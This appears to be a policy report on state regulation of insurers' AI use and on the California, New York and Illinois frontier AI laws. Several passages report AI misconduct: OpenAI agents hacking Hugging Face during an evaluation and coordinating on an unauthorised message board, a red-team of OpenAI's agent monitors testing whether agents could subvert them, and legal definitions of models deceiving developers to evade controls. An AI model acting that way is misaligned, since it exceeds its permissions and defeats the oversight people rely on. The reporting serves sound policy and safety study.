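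One trade letter in the NAIC's collected comments on version 2.0 called for the "complete elimination" of Exhibit D, describing it as an "overly burdensome manual process". Regulators kept the exhibit but removed a column that made insurers repeat the same information for every kind of data. At the March meeting, Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, an AI governance company, said that governing AI was a larger burden for regional and smaller insurers, which tend to have fewer people working on it full time. Letting a department stop after Exhibit A should help those companies most.

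Several groups worried that different states would ask the same company the same questions. The health insurers' associations AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association also wanted the states to avoid annual financial statement season. Houdek said the pilot should start after 1 March and that states would coordinate as much as possible. When the pilot states questioned a company in an insurance group, they coordinated with one another and contacted states outside the pilot.

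Under version 5.0, an insurer can refer to an answer it has already given another state. Regulators "may accept" that answer if it is still current, but they can also insist on a new one. In November, California was separately seeking information from insurers about their use of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The pilot's rules allow separate requests, but this one shows that the companies' concern was reasonable. A confidential shared database of answers, like the one for reviews of pricing models, would spare insurers some repetition and let a small state read what a larger one had obtained.

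Snyder asked in March whether insurers' answers would stay confidential. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's commissioner, said his state would use the questionnaire in financial analysis, which preserves confidentiality. Doug Ommen said Iowa would use it under its examination powers, which also preserve confidentiality. The same protection may not apply in states that sent the questionnaire as a separate inquiry. Version 5.0 provides for confidentiality only as far as the requesting state's own authority allows, and advises regulators to cite the statutes that apply. A department with weak confidentiality laws therefore has good reason to use the questionnaire as part of an examination.

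Lela Ladd of Wyoming's department asked whether the questions would create new requirements. Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff said that they were not meant to, and the instructions to Exhibit B now state this explicitly. An insurer that admits to having no AIS Program therefore breaks no rule of the Supplement, though the admission gives the department a reason to look more closely. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat a pilot request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect the scope of later examinations. This advice is sensible because regulators are supposed to use the answers when they plan an examination.

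### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers, spoke to the working group about how companies govern different kinds of AI. Predictive AI, such as a pricing or fraud model, scores, ranks or flags something. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a claim, and its output can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps, which may include changing records or issuing payments.

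For each kind, Imsirovic described evidence that would show an insurer's controls at work:

- **Predictive:** the insurer changed a threshold, restricted the model or added human review after monitoring found a problem.
- **Generative:** the insurer tested the system again when the vendor updated the underlying model.
- **Agentic:** the insurer tests the system's permissions, logs its actions and can stop it and return to a safe state.

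Imsirovic cautioned that these labels do not show how much is at stake. An agent that makes narrow administrative changes to policies may need less control than one that pays claims. The control needed depends on how important the decision is, how much the system does alone, whether the insurer can explain the result, how quickly the system can change and how much the insurer relies on a vendor.

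Version 5.0, introduced about two weeks later, reflects only part of this. In the narrative form of Exhibit B, regulators ask how the insurer assesses a system's autonomy and whether its actions are reversible. But Exhibit A puts generative and agentic models in the same column, so a chatbot that answers questions is counted together with an agent that pays claims. The two need very different scrutiny, and separate counts would help a small department choose what to examine first. As an example of what could go wrong, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's department said an agent trying to be helpful might permanently delete a company's claims data to free up storage.

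An insurer can also change the risk without changing the model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which frontier models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Raising their computing budget from 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to 100 million improved their performance by 59%, with no retraining. Better tools or wider permissions can have a similar effect. Exhibit C covers a model's version and last test date but has no specific question about its tools or permissions. If an insurer gave an existing model the power to issue payments, the version number would stay the same. Rodriguez reported that Connecticut's December proposal would require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions.

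Ommen asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing. Imsirovic had seen little documentation and said that most of what he learned came from conversation. The answer he heard most consistently was that a human was "in the loop". He suggested that a company should be able to show a case in which someone challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. A request for such a case would be a good addition to Exhibit C, because an examiner can judge a concrete case without understanding how the model works. If an insurer cannot find one, its reviewer probably approves everything.

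### The November vote

The NAIC scheduled its Fall National Meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas (*2026 Fall National Meeting*, 2026) and planned to consider version 7.0 there. In early December, the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*, which records comment periods for drafts, did not show the Supplement as open for comment. The NAIC may have adopted the Supplement or delayed it, and the index does not report which. The proposed registry of data and model vendors was still under revision. On 16 November, a separate working group on third-party data and models released a new draft of the registry proposal for comment until 30 December.

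The NAIC published early lessons from the pilot in June. Insurers were eager to give feedback, some questions and definitions needed clarifying, and the use of AI varied widely between companies and kinds of insurance. The states also found their collaboration "invaluable". These lessons are useful for improving the questionnaire, but they do not cover how many models insurers reported, how many answers were wrong, or whether any state took action as a result.

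### Whether it helped departments without specialists

The pilot was a weak test of how thinly staffed departments might manage, because the states volunteered and several, including California and Pennsylvania, had plenty of actuaries. Georgia, Michigan and Wyoming, which had almost none, sent people to the working group's meetings but did not join the pilot. Iowa, which had two actuaries, is a better guide, but it had the support of nearly weekly meetings, which departments that use the questionnaire later may not have.

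Nicole Crockett of Florida's department said in August that the process had been effective because of the states' engagement and collaboration. That is plausible, but the states' willingness to take part doesn't show that they examined AI well. The Supplement is also optional, so a department that is short of staff or reluctant to confront an insurer can choose not to use it.

An evaluation of the pilot should first check whether departments with few specialists use the questionnaire at all, and whether they go beyond Exhibit A. A department that only collects the counts gains some information but little else. It would be more persuasive if these departments began asking follow-up questions that led insurers to correct a model, stop using it or compensate customers. The NAIC could publish totals for these outcomes without naming any company, and compare them with results from similar departments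 that did not use the questionnaire.

The NAIC could also measure the effect on expertise directly. Its pricing-model actuaries have already built a fake rate filing with 30 faults to test AI models. It could similarly create a fake completed Supplement with errors such as a misleading accuracy figure, a missing vendor or a test that predates the current version of a model. Examiners from small departments could review it, half alone and half after discussing it with regulators from other states. If both groups missed most of the faults, the states would need specialists more than a better form. If the examiners who discussed it did much better, the meetings would be the pilot's feature most worth keeping.

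Neither exercise would show whether insurers answer truthfully. Specialists would have to test a sample of the models and compare the results with the insurers' answers, much as the NAIC once compared private credit ratings with its own analysts' grades. Even a few dozen tests a year would give insurers a reason to answer carefully and a department with no specialists some idea of how far to trust the forms it receives.

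## Colorado, Connecticut and California writing their own AI rules for insurers

Three of the states in the pilot, Colorado, Connecticut and California, have also been developing their own AI oversight. Colorado has gone furthest, with a statute, a binding regulation and a draft of the kind of numerical test that the NAIC left out of its bulletin, but it has struggled to finish the test.

### Colorado's 2021 statute

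The bill passed the Senate by 21 votes to 14 and the House by 41 to 23, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2021, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The law bans unfair discrimination based on race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits in any insurance practice, from marketing to claims. It also directs the commissioner to write rules on external consumer data, meaning information that insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting, such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and education.

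The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) defines unfair discrimination to include the use of data or a model that correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately bad outcome for people with that trait. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. This condition protects ordinary pricing, so a score that makes one group pay 10% more is probably lawful if that group's claims cost about 10% more.

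The commissioner must write separate rules for each type of insurance and each practice after holding public meetings with insurers, agents and consumer representatives. The rules must give insurers a way to show that they have tested for discrimination. Insurers do not have to ask customers their race. They also do not have to test traditional factors, such as medical history, unless those factors are in a model that also uses external data.

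### The governance regulation

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance underwriting and held its first public meeting on 17 February 2022, according to its invitation, *You're Invited*. It published drafts of a governance regulation in February and May 2023, JD Supra reported, and the final version took effect that November. Life insurers that use external data must keep inventories of their data and models, rank the risks, handle consumer complaints and keep checking for discrimination, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *CO Division of Insurance Finalizes AI, Data Regulations Impacting Insurers*.

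Much of this resembles the NAIC's bulletin, which followed three weeks later, but Colorado's version is binding. It is also narrower than the state's statute, because it only requires insurers to look for racial discrimination.

In October 2025 Colorado extended the regulation to car and health insurers. According to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025), these insurers had to report on their progress by 1 December 2025 and on their compliance by 1 July 2026 and every year after that. The compliance report gives the title and qualifications of each person responsible for meeting the rules. If a health insurer uses external data, or a model using such data, to help decide whether to refuse or change a request for treatment, a health care provider acting for the insurer must take ultimate responsibility for the decision.

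### Inferring race from a name and an address

Because insurers need not collect data on race, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released in September 2023, would have life insurers estimate it. The method is called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for how common the first name is in each group and how much of each group lives in the applicant's area. For an invented applicant, the calculation might look like this:

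| Group | Share of people with this surname | People with this first name, per 1,000 of the group | People in this area, per 10,000 of the group | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 19% |
| Black | 30% | 2 | 4 | 2.40 | 76% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4% | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1% |

Each probability is the group's product divided by the total, 3.16. The method assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within a group, which is only roughly true.

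To run the draft's regressions, an insurer must put each applicant in one group, but the draft does not specify how to turn the probabilities into groups. An insurer that picked the most likely group would label this applicant Black, and would be wrong about a quarter of the time in similar cases. Such errors usually make a gap look smaller. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, but a fifth of those it labels Black are White, it will measure a gap of 4.8 percentage points instead of 6, which puts it below the draft's threshold of 5.

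### Testing approvals and prices

The insurer would first check whether it approves Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants at a different rate from White applicants. It would use logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. A gap would lead to further testing only if it were at least 5 percentage points and had a p-value below 0.05.

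Suppose the insurer has 10,000 applicants and the adjustments make no difference:

| Estimated group | Applicants | Approved | Gap from White applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 90% | – | – |
| Hispanic | 2,000 | 86% | 4 points | Statistically significant but too small for further testing |
| Black | 1,000 | 83% | 7 points | Further testing |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,000 | 91% | None against the group | Not statistically significant |

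The insurer can stop looking at the gap for Hispanic applicants, even though it amounts to 80 extra refusals, compared with 70 for Black applicants.

The second check covers the price per $1,000 of life insurance. An insurer has to investigate if a group's price differs from that of White customers by a statistically significant amount and is at least 5% above the average for all policies. Suppose the average is $2.00, and White customers pay $1.96, Hispanic customers $2.08 and Black customers $2.12, with both groups' differences from White customers statistically significant. The insurer has to investigate the price for Black customers, which is 6% above the average. It doesn't have to investigate the price for Hispanic customers, which is about 6% above that for White customers but only 4% above the average.

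To investigate, the insurer would run two more regressions, one with every variable used to make the decision or set the price, and another that adds estimated race. If the coefficient for any piece of external data differed between the two, the draft would treat that data as unfairly discriminatory and require the insurer to fix the problem.

This step is badly flawed. Suppose an insurer charges $1 plus one cent for each point of a risk score it buys from a vendor. White customers average 96 points and Black customers 112, so the score causes the entire gap in prices. But a regression on the score already reproduces every price, so adding race changes nothing and the score passes.

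Real pricing formulas are rarely that simple, so the regression will fit them imperfectly and the coefficients will nearly always move a little. The draft sets no minimum change, so a move from 0.500 to 0.499 would count as unfair discrimination. An insurer could fail the test because its formula is curved and the regression fits a straight line.

The more serious problem is that the draft checks how the insurer's decisions vary by race, but not how deaths do. Under the statute, a price gap is unfair if it is larger than the difference in costs can reasonably explain. A better test would check whether the score predicts deaths equally well within each group, although a life insurer may need decades to record enough deaths to run it.

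The first stage is more useful, even to a department with no actuaries, because the insurer does the calculations and reports a gap that anyone can compare with a threshold. The department would still need help to check the calculations.

### Where the testing rule stands

Colorado took comments on the draft until 26 October 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the state's aim overall but gave its own views on how to design the tests. In June 2024 the trade group ACLI presented a rival draft.

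The first test results were due in April 2024, but Colorado had not adopted the rule. That October the Colorado Division of Insurance told life insurers that their next annual reports could leave out testing. A year later, the division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) repeated the waiver for the reports due in December 2025 and stated that the division would expect later reports to describe the tests.

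In June 2026 the division dropped that expectation. Life, car and health insurers can leave out the description until Colorado adopts a testing rule for their type of insurance, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The rest of the governance regulation still applies, so insurers must have a system for detecting racial discrimination. But nearly five years after the governor signed the statute, the state had not decided how they should measure it.

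Commissioner Conway said in August that insurers had become comfortable with the statute. Part of the reason may be that the requirement most likely to produce an awkward result has never taken effect.

### Connecticut's proposal

In February 2024, Connecticut replaced its April 2022 notice on big data and discrimination with a version of the NAIC's bulletin, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024). The state added an annual certification, but Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) asked whether the department's move away from its earlier focus on data signalled a softer stance. Adopting a shared text can raise the standard in a state that has none, but it can also lower the standard in a state that already had stricter rules.

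The proposal that Rodriguez reported on 4 December 2026 would require insurers to test AI in underwriting and claims continually, whereas the NAIC's bulletin leaves retesting to the insurer's judgment. Insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. The proposal's effect will depend on how often insurers must test, what counts as a failure and whether the department sees the results. Testing every quarter against a fixed error rate, for example, would be a far stricter requirement than testing regularly by a measure the insurer chose.

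The requirement to halt unauthorized actions seems aimed at agentic AI. Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent pay claims of up to $5,000 and the agent tries to pay $50,000. The insurer would need a control that blocks the payment or stops the agent. An examiner could ask to see the control work in a test system, and could judge the result without understanding the model.

Colorado's statute suits AI agents less well. It defines an algorithm as a process that "informs human decision making", so an AI agent that settles claims with no human involved might fall outside the definition. The general ban on unfair discrimination would still cover the result.

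### California's survey

California is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 its insurance department launched the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey, which asks insurers where they use AI, how they govern it, what their vendors do and how AI affects their operations. Insurance Journal reported that replies are due on 30 December. The department will also hold an online workshop on 15 December, open to consumers, insurers, researchers and technology developers. It will cover transparency, fairness, privacy, human oversight, accountability and insurers' responsibility for their vendors' technology.

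The department will use the survey and workshop to decide whether it needs more consumer safeguards, transparency standards or guidance. It has not committed to writing a rule. The workshop comes two weeks before the survey closes, so the public will have to comment without the full results. A second workshop after the department has published a summary would be more useful.

### The cost in money and time

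The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2021) classed the statute as affecting state spending but not state revenue, so the legislature took on a cost without new revenue to cover it. Under the testing draft, insurers would do most of the work because they would run the regressions, but the division would still have to check the results and hold separate public meetings for each kind of insurance. It is too early to total the costs in Connecticut and California.

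Colorado took 28 months to go from a signed statute to a governance regulation for life insurers, and almost two more years to extend the regulation to auto and health insurers. The NAIC took 40 months to go from its AI principles to its bulletin. Colorado was somewhat faster working alone and produced a binding rule, but only after its legislature had given the commissioner the authority to write one.

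### Whether other states can use the work

New York has come closest to following Colorado. Its proposed circular letter of 2024 included detailed quantitative tests and used Colorado's term for external data. A commentator quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* called it "consistent with Colorado's regulatory approach". But the letter is guidance rather than a regulation. A state with few actuaries would gain more from a finished test it could adopt as written, and Colorado does not have one.

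Regulators in other states also cannot easily see the reports insurers file with Colorado. Companies file them through SERFF, where regulators can see only their own state's filings. The statute makes the documents confidential and does not expressly allow sharing them with regulators elsewhere, although other Colorado laws might. The commissioner may publish combined or anonymised data, which would at least show other departments what kinds of external data insurers buy.

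Colorado's statute requires the rules to let insurers use data and models that the state's insurance division has already assessed and found not to be unfairly discriminatory. If Colorado cleared a vendor's score that insurers use nationally, Wyoming's insurance department could start from that finding. It would need to know how Colorado had tested the score and whether the vendor had changed it since.

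Colorado's experience somewhat supports the view that leading states develop methods that an association can later spread. Its governance rule shows that a state can require insurers to keep inventories and name the people responsible, and the NAIC could turn those requirements into a model regulation without much technical work.

The competing view is that an association moves at the pace of its most reluctant members. This view fits the 2025 disagreement over a model law, in which Conway pressed for action and Iowa's Doug Ommen called it premature. But according to Hilton, Ommen told the same meeting that he did not mean legal action was unnecessary. Other states' reluctance also cannot explain why Colorado's own testing rule stalled, because Colorado could adopt it without their votes.

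A more likely explanation is that the test is hard to design and the companies that would have to run it have strong views about it. A single state may also have too little data. Suppose an insurer has 240 White applicants and 20 Black applicants in Colorado, and approves 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. The gap is twice the draft's threshold, but it would not be statistically significant with so few people, so the insurer could stop testing. Counting applicants from other states would often solve this problem, but the draft leaves open whether insurers should do so.

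The NAIC could help design a test before its members agree on a rule. Its actuaries could run Colorado's draft on data from several states and on hypothetical insurers whose models discriminate in known ways. Such a trial would probably have quickly shown that a score can cause the whole price gap and still pass. The NAIC would first have to let its pricing-model team study disparate impact.

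## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

States have only just begun to oversee the developers whose models insurers build on. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

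### Which companies and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any further training by the developer. A few duties apply to everyone who trains such a model, but most apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid these duties by training its model in a small subsidiary, much as life insurers moved liabilities into captives.

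The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that did $800 million in damage and hurt nobody would not qualify. The definition also excludes the unfair prices and wrongly denied claims that insurance departments investigate.

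### What developers must publish and report

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

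When a large developer releases a new model, it also publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

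The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The state can penalise it for breaking its framework or for making materially false statements about the risks, but not for writing a weak framework, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which all three laws define in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results
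- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes a death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under these definitions. Such a theft is probably one of the incidents a state would most want to know about.

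| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
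| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who sues for violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
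| Who pays for oversight | No provision | Large developers | Large developers |
| Required number of staff | None | None | None |

The New York and Illinois agencies can also fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day on their own authority.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. A state without its own frontier law can read everything developers publish to comply with these laws, but it does not receive the confidential reports.

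### Three offices and their money

California and Illinois gave the work to emergency agencies. These agencies presumably know a good deal about disasters and handling sensitive threats, but they do not usually examine companies. New York's final text puts the office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose superintendent is also the state's insurance regulator and therefore a member of the NAIC.

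New York's choice has advantages because the department already demands confidential models from companies and argues with them about the results. It has also investigated shadow insurance and has more actuaries than most states. But those actuaries have no special knowledge of whether a language model could help someone make a pathogen, so the office will need people from outside insurance. The office also has the widest powers of the three. It can write rules that require companies to report more, such as by providing further information after an incident or sending the office their frameworks.

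In New York and Illinois, large developers pay proportionate shares of the cost of administering the law, so money need not be the obstacle. If an office spent $5 million a year and ten companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Illinois can also recover shortfalls from earlier years. California's law includes no such charge, so its Office of Emergency Services has to pay for staff from its ordinary budget or ask the legislature for more money. None of the three laws requires anyone in the responsible office to have technical training.

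Illinois has since added an AI Cabinet of experts and agency representatives, according to *Illinois Governor Creates Cabinet to Explore AI Regulation* (Szalinski, 2026). Its tasks include analysing AI incidents and sharing the lessons. The members are unpaid and will develop policy proposals through 2027, so the cabinet may give useful advice but cannot replace full-time reviewers.

In California and New York, the officials who read the incident reports are also not the ones who can sue. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to other agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. If nobody in the first office recognises that a report is serious, the lawyers may never see it. Illinois avoids this by having developers report to both sets of officials.

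### The technical work these laws create

| Task | Skill | Access | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a safety framework | Specialists in cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks | The unredacted framework and the test results behind the summaries | Almost none |
| Investigating an incident | Engineers who can reconstruct what a model did from its records | Logs, the staff involved and preferably the model | Enough to search large logs and repeat parts of the episode |
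| Assessing an auditor's report | Knowledge of auditing and of the ways safety tests go wrong | The full report and the auditor's working papers | Little, unless the state repeats some of the tests |
| Deciding whether a model needs testing | Current knowledge of what earlier tests covered and what has changed since | Past results, and the model's tools and permissions | Little for the decision, much more for the test |

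Anyone can check that a framework has something under each of the ten headings the laws list, but judging the substance is much harder. OpenAI's framework, for example, puts a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that preliminary evaluations could not rule out that level. A state reviewer would have to ask how many systems count as "many", whether the company's test targets resembled well-defended real ones, and whether the safeguards it added were the ones it had promised in its framework. Only someone with experience of breaking into networks could judge the test targets with any confidence.

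The first difficulty with an incident is deciding whether the law covers it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An attack like this that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would be a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls. Someone would then have to decide whether the evaluation was designed to provoke that deception, and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer answers these questions first, because it decides whether to file a report.

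Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the hack with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice for more data and more experiments because their initial data was too limited. An official who had only the "short and plain statement" that the laws require would struggle even to notice that something was missing. New York can require more by rule, but the California and Illinois laws include no comparable power.

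None of the three laws lets a state order a test or demand access to a model. An official who concludes that a model needs testing can ask the developer, refer the matter to the federal government or warn the public. Reaching that conclusion also takes skill, because new tools or more computing can change the risk after the last test, as with insurers' models.

A state could afford the computing for a serious test, though it takes far more than an office laptop can provide. In an earlier evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several leading models ten attempts each at a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or a billion per model.

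California's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, on whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss models the legislature meant to include.

### What experienced evaluators did in 2026

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. On 1 December 2026 it published the results of a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that went through a security review and has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest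 cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what the model can do but is little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the network, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and that AISI expected it to defeat models for some time. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and about $50 in computing. Even at ten times that cost per run, all 12 runs would have come to only $6,000. The scarce resources were the five months of specialists' time and access to a model without its safeguards. A state that bought one excellent cyber test could find it too easy for new models within months, so it would need people who keep building new tests.

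METR's other case needed far fewer people. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that OpenAI let them see its internal code, documents and the monitors' instructions, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page internal report for OpenAI.

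If each review takes two people three weeks, reviewing six developers would take 36 person-weeks. That is less than one full-time employee's working year, though preparation and follow-up would add to it. A small state could pay for that, but it would have more trouble recruiting someone good enough and much more trouble getting access. OpenAI invited these reviewers in, chose to give them its code and received the full report. Under the three laws, a state official has no right to the access, the code or the full report.

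Under these laws, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A state reading that description would have no independent way to know whether the developer's monitors worked. OpenAI could have described its system accurately and in good faith without knowing about the vulnerabilities that two outsiders found in three weeks.

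### The federal testing body and the case for leaving the work to it

The federal government has its own evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order that June set up a framework for this early access, but companies take part voluntarily.

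OpenAI argues that CAISI should lead. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier AI requires "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". He would leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems, who he thinks can handle them better. States would still require published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, preferably through matching laws.

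He is right about some of this. Judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified information, and even the British institute had help from its national cyber agency with Zero Energy. Fifty state laboratories building their own versions of these tests would waste scarce experts. But OpenAI also has an interest in the answer. Under its plan, the body with the most expertise would be one whose tests companies were free to decline until at least mid-2026, while the governments with binding laws would do no deep technical work.

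The reply is that states don't need to replicate CAISI to enforce their own laws. They mainly need to determine whether a company did what it publicly said it would, and audits, disclosure and a few shared specialists could help considerably with that. The METR exercise supports this, because its reviewers relied on OpenAI's code, documents and staff. Lehane himself praises Illinois for requiring independent verification. But someone in the state still has to understand what an auditor has verified, which is itself a kind of technical review.

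This reply is weaker on the question of how dangerous a model is. Companies write the disclosures, auditors have so far had no part in the state system, and state AI regulators have no shared staff. States would do better to use CAISI's findings on dangerous capabilities than to repeat its tests. The three laws don't entitle states to see those findings, so states would have to negotiate for access and would need at least one person able to read the findings critically.

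### When compliance with federal rules counts

All three legislatures expected federal rules eventually. Each law allows a state agency to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer can follow in place of certain state requirements. Once a developer declares that it will do so, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. A state attorney general could therefore enforce federal guidance that no federal agency enforces. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* suggests that these provisions also weaken the case for implied preemption, in which a court finds that federal law displaces state law even though Congress did not say so.

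In California and New York, the arrangement covers only incident reporting. In Illinois it can also cover the framework and audit duties, but the federal document must meet all of the law's conditions, including one that it require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The difference could matter soon. If federal guidance used the states' definition of an incident and called for a report to a federal agency within ten days, California could accept it, since its own deadline is 15 days, but New York probably could not, since its deadline is 72 hours. If the guidance set a 72-hour deadline but left out audits, New York could accept it but Illinois could not. CAISI's voluntary testing would not qualify in any of the three states, because testing a model is neither incident reporting nor an audit.

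Recognition could also leave a state with less information. New York requires a developer that follows a federal reporting rule to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. California and Illinois do not, so a developer could satisfy either state's law by reporting only to the federal government. Agencies in those two states should ask for copies before designating any rule, because they cannot easily tell whether a developer met the standard without seeing its reports.

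Whether two sets of requirements are "substantially equivalent" is partly a legal question, but answering it also takes technical judgment, for example about whether a federal definition of loss of control would cover the same events as the state definition. Three agencies will have to make that judgment about the same federal text, and they may well disagree.

### The Illinois audits from 2028

California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, in New York after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Illinois kept the requirement, and large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification.

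The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. For security, the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, disclosure and honest statements. It must also describe any important departures from them, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

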